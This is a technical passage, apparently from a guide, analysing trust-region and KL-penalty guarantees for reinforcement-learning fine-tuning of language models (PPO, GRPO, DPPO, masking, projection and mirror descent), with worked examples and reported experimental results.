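One reply to these criticisms is that PPO does not need the trust-region bound, because it fits the mirror-learning framework. The clipped objective equals the surrogate minus

the average of max(0, (ρ − clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)) × A), with a drawn from π(·|s).

This penalty is never negative. It is zero whenever all the ratios are within the range, so its slope at the old policy is also zero. It therefore meets both conditions for a drift, so the framework's theorem guarantees monotonic improvement and convergence to an optimal policy.

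The *Guide* sets out this argument in full but says the exact maximisation required by the theorem is infeasible, since PPO estimates its objective from samples and takes a limited number of gradient steps. It also cites two convergence proofs specific to PPO. One covers a slightly modified version with a very wide network, and the other proves convergence to a local optimum under more realistic assumptions. An algorithm can converge in the long run even if some of its updates lower the policy's value.

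Even exact maximisation of the clipped objective would not guarantee improvement for a network, because its states share parameters. In the two-choice task with q = 0.08 and exact advantages, the clipped objective is highest at q = 0.096, where the ratio for choosing 1 reaches 1.2. Every ratio is within the clipping range and the drift is zero, but the return falls from 0.0832 to 0.0814.

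## Trust regions for language models that write long answers

For a language model, each state is the text so far. Training usually applies no discount and gives a single reward R at the end of the answer, for example 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, so J(π) is the average of R. The bounds then depend on the number of tokens T, often in the thousands for reasoning models, instead of on 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

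In this section, π is the rollout policy, which generated the sampled answers, and π' is the policy being trained. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no update can change J by more than 1.

### GRPO

PPO usually trains a second network to estimate values. For language models, this network takes a lot of memory and compute, and its estimates are often inaccurate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipped objective but estimates advantages by comparing several answers the model writes to the same prompt. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward. The original version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

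If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each token in the correct answers gets an advantage of 0.75, and each token in the wrong ones gets −0.25, even if it belongs to a sensible step. These errors cancel over many samples, because the average reward of all answers that continue from a given token is that token's Q-value.

### Why the rollout policy differs from the trained one

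Most systems write answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs give slightly different probabilities. Li and colleagues trace this mismatch to several causes:

- **Rounding.** The result of adding floating-point numbers depends on the order of the additions, and the two programs add in different orders and often at different precision.
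- **Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which ones it selects, and the probabilities then jump.
- **Stale samples.** The weights change while the system is still using answers from an earlier version. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, each batch of answers served four gradient steps.

Suppose a difference in routing gives a sampled token a probability of 0.001 in the rollout program and 0.9 in the training program. The probability ratio is 900, even though training has not changed the policy. (Li and colleagues reverse the two probabilities, which would make the ratio 1/900.) If the advantage is negative, PPO's objective does not clip this ratio, so numerical noise multiplies the gradient by 900.

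Mismatch also undermines the argument for guaranteed improvement. That argument depends on the old policy being one of the candidates, so that the best candidate is at least as good. But the training program may be unable to reproduce the rollout policy exactly with any weights. The lower bound can then be negative for every available policy, including the one with unchanged weights.

Engineers can reduce the mismatch by using higher precision, or by recording which experts the rollout program selects and replaying those selections in training. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) assumes that some mismatch will remain and proposes correcting the probability ratio instead.

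### Bounds for an answer of T tokens

Let α be the largest TV between the two policies in any state, and K the largest KL(π‖π'). Advantages here are between −1 and 1, so the steps of the trust-region proof show that the surrogate's error at token t is at most 4α times the TV between the two policies' distributions of the preceding text. The bounds differ in how they limit that TV.

1. **Counting disagreements.** By the coupling argument from the section on the lower bound, the TV before token t is at most (t − 1)α. Adding up the tokens gives an error of at most 2T(T − 1)α². By Pinsker's inequality this is at most T(T − 1)K.
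2. **Adding up KL.** The log-ratio of two texts' probabilities is the sum of the log-ratios of their tokens. The KL between the distributions of the preceding text is therefore at most (t − 1)K, and by Pinsker's inequality the TV is at most √((t − 1)K/2). The sum over tokens is at most (4/3)T^1.5 K.
3. **Using the whole answer.** Let D be the expected total KL(π‖π') along an answer. The TV before any token is at most √(D/2), so the error is at most 2T√(KD).

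Li and colleagues derived the second and third bounds. The total variation distance between the distributions grows only with the square root of the length, because many small shifts in different tokens are hard to distinguish from chance variation. Counting disagreements ignores this and treats each small shift as if it separated the distributions by its full amount.

They illustrate the bounds with T = 4,096 and K = 10⁻⁴:

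| Bound | Further assumptions | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| T(T − 1)K | None | 1,677 |
| (4/3)T^1.5 K | None | 35.0 |
| 2T√(KD) | D = 0.01 | 8.2 |
| 4Tα × TV between whole answers | α = 0.005, TV between whole answers = 0.05 | 4.1 |

Much of the improvement in the last two rows comes from the further assumptions. If every token had a KL of 10⁻⁴, D would be 0.41, and the third bound would allow an error of 52, which is more than the second bound allows. The third bound grows linearly with T only if D stays fixed as answers get longer.

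### How small a change the bounds can certify

Li and colleagues describe their result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of monotonic improvement for long answers. But for a reward between 0 and 1, an error of 4.1 is more than four times the largest possible change in return. The assumption behind that figure gives a tighter bound by itself, since if the TV between whole answers is 0.05, the average reward cannot change by more than 0.05.

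To certify an improvement, the surrogate's predicted gain must exceed the error bound. We can estimate how large the predicted gain could be:

1. It equals the covariance, over sampled answers, between the reward and the sum of ρₜ − 1, where ρₜ is the probability ratio of token t.
2. The standard deviation of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most ½.
3. The terms ρₜ − 1 are uncorrelated under the rollout policy. For ratios near 1, the average of (ρₜ − 1)² is about twice the KL, so the sum has a variance of about 2D.
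4. The predicted gain is therefore at most about ½√(2D) = √(D/2).

With D = 0.01 the limit is 0.07, far below 4.1. For the third bound, √(D/2) exceeds 2T√(KD) only if K is below 1/(8T²), however small D is. The second bound allows a larger K. Since D is at most TK, it can guarantee a gain only if K is below 9/(32T²), which for 4,096 tokens is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, about 6,000 times smaller than the value in the example. Even in the best case, the guaranteed gain from one update is only 0.0015.

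Li and colleagues' constants are twice as large as necessary, because the Q-values of two tokens in the same state can differ by at most 1. The sharper constant raises the limit on K to 6.7 × 10⁻⁸, which makes little practical difference. At a KL of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to about 0.5001. Rounding a number to bfloat16, a common training format, can change it by 0.4%, so the numerical mismatch alone may exceed the limit.

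### A bound that cannot certify a gain

Qi and colleagues prove both the bound from counting disagreements and one based on average divergence. Let N be the sum of the TVs at each token of an answer, averaged over answers from the rollout policy. Then

J(π') − J(π) ≥ predicted gain − 4N.

The surrogate's error for token t is the average of R(ρₜ − 1)(1 − ρ_rest), where ρ_rest is the probability ratio of the text after t. The average of |ρₜ − 1| is twice the TV at that token. The average of |1 − ρ_rest| is twice the TV between the two policies' continuations, so it is at most 2. Multiplying these two averages and summing over the tokens gives 4N.

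This penalty grows more slowly with length than the quadratic one, and Qi and colleagues present it as a closer match to algorithms that limit the divergence of each token. But the step that bounds the error also bounds the predicted gain, which is the average of R × Σ(ρₜ − 1). Since R is at most 1, the predicted gain cannot exceed the sum of the averages of |ρₜ − 1|, which is 2N. This is at most half the penalty, so the right-hand side is never above −2N.

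Under the bound, the return falls by at most 4N if the predicted gain is not negative. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit without using the surrogate. The total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over whole answers is at most N, so the return can fall by at most N.

In principle, the quadratic bound can guarantee a gain, but only if α is below 1/(T − 1), because the predicted gain is at most 2Tα and the penalty is 2T(T − 1)α². For an answer of 4,096 tokens, that limit is about 0.00024. At that limit, coupled runs of the two policies would disagree on about one token per answer.

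### Dropping whole answers

Li and colleagues propose trust region masking, which discards an answer if KL(π‖π') exceeds a threshold at any token. The calculation uses the full vocabulary and needs no extra run of the model, because the system can store the rollout probabilities and already computes the new ones in training. Another version tests the average KL per token, and the two tests can be combined.

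They argue that blocking individual tokens cannot restore the guarantee, because it changes the gradient but leaves the two policies as far apart as before. They acknowledge that dropping whole answers has the same limitation. Their guarantee requires the KL to be below the threshold in every state the policies can reach, so it applies only when the mask removes nothing. A low rejection rate is not enough, since the few rejected answers may have very large probability ratios and account for much of the surrogate.

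They therefore propose masking for two more modest purposes, showing when the condition fails and removing the noisiest gradients. They recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70%, although a rate of 70% already means that the condition fails.

They also prove a bound that doesn't need the condition:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ predicted gain on accepted answers − B − r − TV between whole answers,

where r is the share of rejected answers and B bounds the surrogate's error on the accepted ones. This bound cannot certify an improvement either. The predicted gain minus B is at most the true change in return from accepted answers, which is at most the TV between whole answers. The right-hand side is therefore at most −r.

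The test on the largest KL is also more likely to reject long answers. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask accepts 66% of answers with 4,096 tokens but only 19% of those with 16,384. Li and colleagues suggest variants that average over the answer to reduce this bias, but these give a weaker guarantee.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on maths problems and tested it on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Adding PPO's clipping to token-level ratio correction made training less stable. Masking kept training stable with either a threshold of 0.05 on the largest KL or one of 0.001 on the average. When the thresholds were doubled, each test failed alone, but the two worked together. The results are learning curves for a single model. The successful threshold of 0.05 is about 3 million times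 the largest K that could certify a gain, so the guarantee doesn't explain the stability.

### Ratio clipping on a large vocabulary

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, most of them very unlikely at any given point. Qi and colleagues argue that probability ratios are a poor measure of change in this setting, and give two examples:

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Within 0.8 to 1.2? | Probability moved |
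|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | No | 0.0099 |
| From 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.808 | Yes | 0.19 |

Clipping removes the incentive for the smaller change but allows a change that moves 19 times as much probability. A rare token whose probability rose by 20% per batch would take 26 batches to go from 0.0001 to 0.01.

To test whether this slows learning, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and removed the clipping limits for tokens with a rollout probability below 0.1. The model learned considerably faster. In a similar run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the tokens that clipping blocked most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which often mark a step in the reasoning. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit helped little, while removing only the lower limit sped up early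 learning, but performance later dropped as the policy lost its randomness.

### DPPO's divergence mask

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), Qi and colleagues' algorithm, tests the divergence instead of the ratio. It blocks a token's gradient if the divergence between the rollout policy and the current policy exceeds a threshold and the update would move the sampled token's ratio further from 1. Like PPO, it always allows updates that move the ratio back towards 1.

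Storing the whole vocabulary's probabilities for every token would take too much memory, so DPPO uses one of two approximations. The binary version distinguishes only the sampled token from all the others, so the TV is |π'(a|s) − π(a|s)|. The other version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and groups the rest. In one run, those 20 tokens held at least 99.4% of the probability.

Both approximations can underestimate the divergence but never overestimate it. The binary version misses any movement of probability among unsampled tokens, as does PPO. Most of the large experiments used the binary version with a TV threshold of 0.2, which would permit the change from 0.99 to 0.80 in the table. That threshold would also let an update reduce a token's probability to zero if it started below 0.2.

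Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach a perfect score. Methods without a trust region collapsed despite very small learning rates, as the mismatch between the two programs grew. DPPO kept the mismatch low and came close to a perfect score.

The choice of old policy also mattered. Many implementations recompute the old probabilities with the training program and limit the new policy's distance from those. When DPPO did this, it collapsed too. This agrees with the theory, which measures distance from the policy that generated the samples. Using the rollout probabilities instead also saves about 25% of the training compute.

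In another test, of how little restriction is needed to prevent collapse, it was enough to block updates with a negative advantage when the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. A limit of 0.8 was too loose to prevent collapse. Answers in this test ran up to 8,000 tokens, and at that length the quadratic bound would require α below 0.000125. The limit that prevented collapse was therefore 4,000 times looser than the one that could guarantee improvement.

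In five larger comparisons using Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores on AIME. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, which uses a mixture of experts, DPPO beat the competing methods even when they replayed the rollout program's choice of experts and DPPO did not. The binary and 20-token versions performed about equally well, so measuring the divergence more accurately made little difference there.

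### Projecting each token's distribution

Clipping and masking discard the gradient of a token that has moved too far. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, instead move its distribution back to the edge of the trust region and keep a gradient. For each token, their method looks for the distribution p that is closest to the network's output q, measured by KL(p‖q), among those with KL(p‖π) no larger than a set limit. The solution has the form

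p(a) ∝ exp([η ln π(a|s) + ln q(a)] / (η + 1)),

and a short numerical search finds the η that meets the limit. If q is already within the limit, it stays unchanged.

For example, suppose the rollout policy gave two tokens equal probability, the network now gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the limit is 0.05. The projection returns 0.66 and 0.34. Training uses these projected probabilities in the surrogate and differentiates through the projection, so the gradient accounts for how the network's output changes them.

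Even apart from the size of the bounds, the projection does not guarantee improvement, for three reasons that are each sufficient on their own. First, it averages log-probabilities, which can produce a policy worse than both of the originals, as the section on mixtures showed. Second, it constrains only the policy in the training objective. The next batch of answers comes from the network's own output, which may lie outside the limit even though an additional penalty pulls it towards the projection. Third, the method checks only the states that occur in the sampled answers.

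To save memory, the method keeps only the most likely tokens, up to 64 per position. Five to ten tokens usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

Becker and colleagues compared the projection with clipping on models of up to 14 billion parameters. These are final success rates for Qwen3-8B after training on maths problems:

| Algorithm | Held-out problems, clipping | Held-out problems, projection | Other maths tests, clipping | Other maths tests, projection |
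|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| PPO with a value network | 60.2% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
| GSPO | 0% | 70.6% | 0% | 58.0% |

GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates one ratio for the whole answer, collapsed with clipping but trained normally with the projection. For GRPO, most of the gain on held-out problems did not carry over to other tests. The projection raised success rates on programming tasks by 7 to 18 percentage points.

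The projection affected about as many tokens as clipping did, so its advantage doesn't come from restraining more tokens. Becker and colleagues have not tested the projection on mixture-of-experts models, where routing changes make the mismatch worst.

### Limits that depend on the position in the answer

A change to an early token affects every token that follows. The divergence at token t therefore contributes to the surrogate's error by an amount at most proportional to T − t, the number of tokens after it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this in CPPO, a variant of DPPO that sets a stricter limit on early tokens than on late ones. CPPO tightens the limit further once the preceding tokens have used up a budget for average divergence.

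This bound is tighter than the one for a uniform limit but still grows with T². With 8,000-token answers and the settings used for one of the models, the penalty falls from about 2.9 million to 360,000. The theorem assumes a fixed budget, but for the base models the budget rises, within limits, when an answer's divergence is higher.

Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models and reported average scores on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME. The table includes CISPO, which caps the ratios but blocks no updates, and both versions of trust region masking.

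| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | Collapsed |
| Masking by largest KL | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Masking by average KL | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Masking by the largest KL, the version closest to Li and colleagues' theorem, did worse than masking by the average on every model. On the largest model, it scored about half as much as GRPO. That model wrote the longest answers, up to 16,000 tokens, so the bias against long answers may explain the low score. CISPO, which blocks no updates, beat DPPO on the three smaller models but collapsed on the largest. This suggests that trust regions help mainly by preventing collapse.

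Small differences in the table may not mean much. The three exams have 90 problems in total, so one point is about one problem, and each score is the best the method reached during training. DPPO and CPPO share an author, so the comparison is not independent. In a separate test on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, randomly reassigning the same limits to different positions lowered the score, which supports the argument that early tokens need stricter limits.

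### Whether a mask keeps the policy inside the region

In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise DPPO for masking out the gradient of a token outside the trust region instead of correcting it. They replace the mask with a smooth quadratic penalty that pulls the policy back, and report more stable and efficient training. Critics of PPO's clipping proposed similar changes for training simulated robots.

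Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, question how DPPO determines whether an update moves the policy further from the rollout policy. DPPO uses only the sampled token's ratio, but raising one token's probability takes probability from others, which can bring the whole distribution closer to the rollout policy. Suppose the rollout policy π gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the current policy π' gives them 0.7, 0.08 and 0.22. KL(π‖π') is then 0.21. If the third token is sampled and has a positive advantage, DPPO with a threshold of 0.15 blocks the update, because the KL is over the threshold and the token's ratio is already 1.1 and would rise. But the update takes probability mainly from the first token, whose probability is above its rollout value, so a small step would lower the KL.

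Their method blocks an update only if it would raise the KL to first order. For a sampled token k with a positive advantage, the KL changes in proportion to

π'(k) − π(k) + Σᵢ π'(i)[π(i) − π'(i)],

and for a negative advantage the sign reverses. DPPO's test uses only the sign of π'(k) − π(k). In the example, that difference is 0.02 and the sum is −0.127, so the KL falls.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two tests on 61 batches of 1,024 answers. On average, 1,435 tokens per batch were outside the trust region, and the tests disagreed on about 82 of them. The KL then rose for 34.2% of the updates that only the new test allowed and 36.9% of those that only DPPO's test allowed. The new test did better in 38 of the 61 batches, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. Both tests are often wrong because the updates for all the other tokens also change each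 token's distribution.

Masks therefore do not confine the policy to the trust region, although the theorems assume it stays there. The methods with a divergence mask still remained stable in both of this study's experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision, where the mismatch is especially large, while GRPO collapsed. Tightening the KL threshold from 0.15 to 0.05 lowered the scores of all the methods tested, although even 0.05 is millions of times too large for the bounds to guarantee an improvement.

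## KL penalties toward a reference model in fine-tuning

Many language-model training recipes contain a second KL penalty, on the distance from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which limits the total change over training. A penalty on the distance from the previous policy limits only each update, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reference is a frozen copy of the starting model and the previous policy is refreshed as training proceeds. The original GRPO clips ratios relative to the previous policy and also subtracts a KL penalty toward the reference.

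### The objective and its optimum

Fine-tuning with a reference penalty maximises

F(π) = J(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the KL compares distributions over whole answers and is averaged over prompts. It equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs along an answer written by π.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, traces the KL penalty to work by Jaques and colleagues in 2017 on fine-tuning sequence models. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, with a controller that changed β by up to 2% per update to keep the KL near a target. Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty in 2022 when they trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and added a term for predicting pretraining text because scores on public benchmarks had dropped. Sources differ on what to call the two orders of KL. Lambert calls KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls it the forward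 KL.

For a given prompt x, this is the same maximisation as a mirror-descent update, with the whole answer y as the action, π_ref in place of the old policy and η = 1/β. The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

### What the penalty guarantees

At π = π_ref the penalty is zero, so F(π_ref) = J(π_ref). The optimum of F scores at least as much, and therefore

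J(π*) ≥ J(π_ref) + β KL(π*‖π_ref).

The objective F is a policy's expected measured reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref, and π* is the policy that maximizes F. The expected measured reward of π* exceeds that of π_ref by at least β times the KL divergence of π* from π_ref. The proof uses only F(π*) ≥ F(π_ref), so the same bound holds for any policy that scores at least as well on F as the reference. If training starts at the reference and no update lowers F, the expected measured reward never falls below its starting level.

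The same inequality limits how far the policy can move from the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, expected reward can rise by at most 1, so the KL is at most 1/β. At β = 0.05, a common setting, the limit is 20, which is enough to raise an answer's probability from two in a billion to 1.

Nothing so far compares the new policy with the previous one. In a simple example, one prompt has two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. The reference gives the better answer with probability 0.1, the current policy gives it with probability 0.9, and β = 1. The table shows the exact maximiser for three choices of penalty, each with a coefficient of 1.

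| Penalty toward | New probability of the better answer | F (before the update: −0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 0.232 | 0.16 |
| Reference and previous policy | 0.622 | −0.19 |
| Previous policy only | 0.961 | −1.09 |

The update with the reference penalty cuts the reward from 0.9 to 0.232, although it maximises its objective exactly. Adding a penalty toward the previous policy slows the fall but doesn't prevent it. The reward can fall this way when β changes during training. A policy with a reward of 0.9 is the optimum for β = 0.23, and if a controller then raises β, the reward will fall.

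### Regularised decision processes

The penalised value does improve monotonically. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin worked out the general theory in 2019 for any penalty Ω that is a strongly convex function of the action probabilities in a state. *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2019) restates their construction, which subtracts Ω(π(·|s)) from the usual one-step return. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) had already defined an operator of this form for a KL penalty toward a baseline policy.

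Let W_π(s) be the expected discounted total of rewards minus penalties from state s onwards. Policy iteration then works much as before:

1. Compute W_π, and let Q̃(s, a) be the reward plus γ times the average W_π at the next state.
2. In each state, choose the distribution p that maximises Σₐ p(a) Q̃(s, a) − Ω(p).
3. Keeping the old distribution would give exactly W_π(s), so the maximum is at least that. As in the mirror-descent proof, it follows that W_π' ≥ W_π in every state.

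In that proof, keeping the old policy incurred no penalty, so the last step could drop the penalties and leave a result about reward alone. Here the old policy is penalized too, so an update can raise W by reducing that penalty even while the reward falls. For the KL penalty, the one-step gain in each state is exactly β KL(π‖π'). In the example, this gain is 1.02, as F rises from −0.86 to 0.16.

The operators are contractions, so the largest remaining gap in penalised value shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that strong convexity also makes the optimal policy unique. This policy maximises the penalised objective but generally not J.

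Networks are trained with gradient steps rather than by solving for the maximum in every state. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that exact gradient ascent with a small enough learning rate never lowers F. Their proof assumes a single prompt, a policy whose scores are linear in fixed features, and a reward that is linear in the same features.

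### The penalty that the code applies

Implementations estimate the KL from sampled tokens, and the choice of estimate can change the objective. Let d = ln(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) for a token a sampled from the current policy.

| Term added to the loss | Its gradient, averaged over sampled tokens |
|---|---|
| d | Zero |
| d²/2 | The gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) |
| exp(−d) − 1 + d | The gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) |

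All three follow because ∇ln π(a|s) averages to zero under π, since the probabilities sum to 1. The gradient of d is ∇ln π, so the first term's gradient averages to zero. The gradient of d²/2 is d∇ln π, which averages to the gradient of the intended KL. In the third term, the factor exp(−d) = π_ref/π turns an average over π into an average over π_ref, which reverses the order of the two policies in the KL.

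The third version is a common default for GRPO. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for that reason, and cites a 2025 finding that its gradient is biased. A policy that maximised J − β KL(π_ref‖π) would still have a value at least β KL(π_ref‖π) higher than the reference's, but it would not be the π* above. The calculation also treats each state separately and assumes fresh samples, so it is only approximate after several gradient steps on one batch.

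### Replacing the reference with the latest policy

If training resets the reference to the latest policy after every round, each round becomes a mirror-descent update. With exact maximisation the guarantee on J returns: no round can lower the expected reward on any prompt. The limit on total drift disappears, because after k rounds

πₖ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(k r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is still the original model. This is the optimum for a fixed reference with β/k as the coefficient. Resets therefore turn a limit on the destination into a limit on speed.

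### Mirror descent in language-model training

The Chinese company Moonshot used an update of this kind to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. Taking logarithms of the exact update gives a target for each answer:

ln(π'(y|x)/π(y|x)) = r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x).

The method fits the network's log-ratios to these targets by least squares, on answers sampled from the old policy π. Z(x) is an average of exp(r/β) over all possible answers, but training uses only a few samples, so Kimi's method replaces ln Z(x) with the mean reward divided by β.

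Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out what this replacement does. By Jensen's inequality the mean reward divided by β is at most ln Z, so the targets are too high to describe a valid distribution, and the fit has to compromise. With unlimited samples and a sufficiently flexible policy, the result is the exact maximiser of

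expected reward − β KL(π'‖π) − (λ/2β) χ²(π'‖π),

where χ² is the average of (π'/π − 1)² under the old policy, and λ ≥ 0 depends on the rewards. The additional penalty is never negative and is zero when the policy stays the same. By the argument for mirror-descent updates, the replacement therefore leaves the improvement guarantee intact.

Using the mean reward makes the update more cautious than the exact update, mostly on hard prompts. Suppose β = 0.1 and the model solves a problem 10% of the time. The exact update would raise this to 99.96%, while the version with the mean reward would raise it to 75%. From a 50% success rate, both exceed 99%. The χ² term doesn't vanish as β shrinks, because its coefficient tends to p(1 − p)/2 for rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of p.

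Caution is useful because the estimate of Z is noisy. Suppose β = 0.05 and a prompt has 16 sampled answers, one of them right. For each wrong answer, the estimate of ln Z from the other 15 is 17.3, so the exact version's target divides that answer's probability by about 32 million, while the mean-reward target divides it by 3.8. If none of the 16 had been right, both targets would have left the probabilities unchanged. Xu and colleagues find that the estimate of Z stabilizes only once the number of samples exceeds roughly 1/p.

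They also bound the shortfall from a perfect reward after one update with estimated targets. It is at most the shortfall the ideal update would leave, plus an error that depends on the sample size, the optimisation error and the largest log-ratio. The bound guarantees an improvement only if this error is smaller than the ideal update's gain. The result assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains the target.

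In the experiments, each batch of answers to maths problems served 16 gradient steps. These are average scores on AIME 2024 and 2025:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Fresh samples for every gradient step | 18.5 | Not tested |
| Mirror descent with mean reward, best β | 19.6 | 44.0 |

The version that estimates Z was highly unstable, even with a much larger β. The two exams have 60 problems in total, and the 7B score varied between 17.6 and 19.6 across three values of β, so the lead over fresh sampling is within the noise. The gain in speed is clearer, since reusing each batch cut the time per token by a factor of about 4.5. GSPO matched the method on the larger model, which suggests that the mirror-descent form isn't necessary for stability there.

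### Coverage collapse

Reward can improve monotonically without training going well. Huang and colleagues prove this using what they call coverage, the expected number of samples needed to obtain a best answer, averaged over prompts. Lower coverage is better, and a model that gives a best answer one time in six has a coverage of 6.

The example has one prompt. The best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. The second-best has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a starting probability of 1/3. At least 1/ε worthless answers share the remaining probability of 1/2. The policy stores a separate score for each answer, so there is no interference between answers. Training follows the exact gradient of F, without sampling noise, at a learning rate of at most 0.2.

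The gradient raises an answer's score in proportion to its current probability times its advantage over the average reward. The second-best answer starts out twice as likely as the best one, so its score rises about twice as fast and it gains most of the probability. By then the average reward is close to 1 − 3ε, so the best answer has only a small advantage. Its probability is also tiny, so it recovers extremely slowly.

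The theorem shows that coverage must rise to between e^(1/(4√ε))/7 and 3e^(1/(4√ε)) before training can come within ε of the best reward and stay there. With ε = 0.0001, the best answer's probability drops below one in ten billion, and recovery takes at least 57 billion steps at a learning rate of 0.2. The expected reward rises at every step while this probability falls, so a check for monotonic improvement would not detect the fall.

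A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model doesn't help. To allow a final reward within ε of the best, the penalty coefficient β can be at most about 2.2ε, and a penalty this weak raises the best answer's probability again only after that probability has fallen exponentially.

In this example, though, a policy that always gave the second-best answer would be within 3ε of the maximum, so the 57 billion steps go toward the last 0.0003 of reward. At ε = 0.001, the theorem requires only about 680 steps. The theorem proves that exponential delay is possible but doesn't show how often the delay noticeably harms a language model's performance.

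### What reference resets achieve

Mirror descent avoids the collapse because it multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), however rare the answer is, and then rescales. The best answer therefore becomes more likely relative to the second-best in every round. Huang and colleagues show that with exact updates, the probability of a best answer never falls on any prompt, and the gap to the best reward after k rounds is at most β ln(C)/k, where C is the starting model's coverage.

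Their main theorem allows for inexact rounds. Over T rounds, suppose each new policy is within a KL(new policy‖exact update) of

1/(64 C T² ln(eT)).

Then the final gap is at most β ln(2C)/T, and on most prompts every policy along the way gives a best answer at least half as often as the starting model does. With C = 10 and β = 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 300 rounds, and each round must meet a strict tolerance, a KL divergence of at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. Training recipes commonly take one to four gradient steps per round.

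Huang and colleagues also bound the total work for several algorithms. For PPO with a KL penalty and resets but no clipping, the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to C/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, again assuming that policies and rewards are linear in the same fixed features. When they add clipping, they set the range just wide enough to leave the exact update unclipped. At their chosen β, this range allows ratios for whole answers from 0.14 to 7.4. Clipping limits the number of samples needed, and the penalty keeps each round easy to solve. For the Kimi method, they need a stronger penalty to control the bias from the mean reward, and the bound on steps worsens to C^(5/4)/ε^(7/2).

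The only experiment uses one prompt with 102 possible answers and exact gradients. The second-highest reward is 0.8, and the starting model gives the best answer with probability 1/16.

| Reference | β | Steps to reach a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

With a fixed reference and β = 1.28, even the exact optimum has a reward of only 0.47, so the strong penalty is usable only with resets. The resets were 2.5 to 14 times faster, which is useful but far from an exponential gain. Solving each round less accurately was also faster here, which suggests that the theorem's tolerance is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. Huang and colleagues treat each answer as a single action and have not tested the theory on a language model.

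### What training recipes do

Recent recipes have no common practice. The table draws on the accounts by Lambert and Huang and colleagues for the named systems.

| Recipe | Year | Treatment of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, ProRL | 2025 | KL penalty with periodic resets |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | 2025 | Log-ratios to the latest policy |
| DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Olmo 3 | 2025 | No KL penalty |
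| GLM-5, Kimi K3, TMax | 2026 | No KL penalty |

Lambert describes the Kimi recipes from K2 onwards as having no reference policy, whereas Huang and colleagues class K2 as implicitly regularised. The two descriptions are compatible if Lambert means a fixed reference model and Huang and colleagues mean regularisation toward the latest policy.

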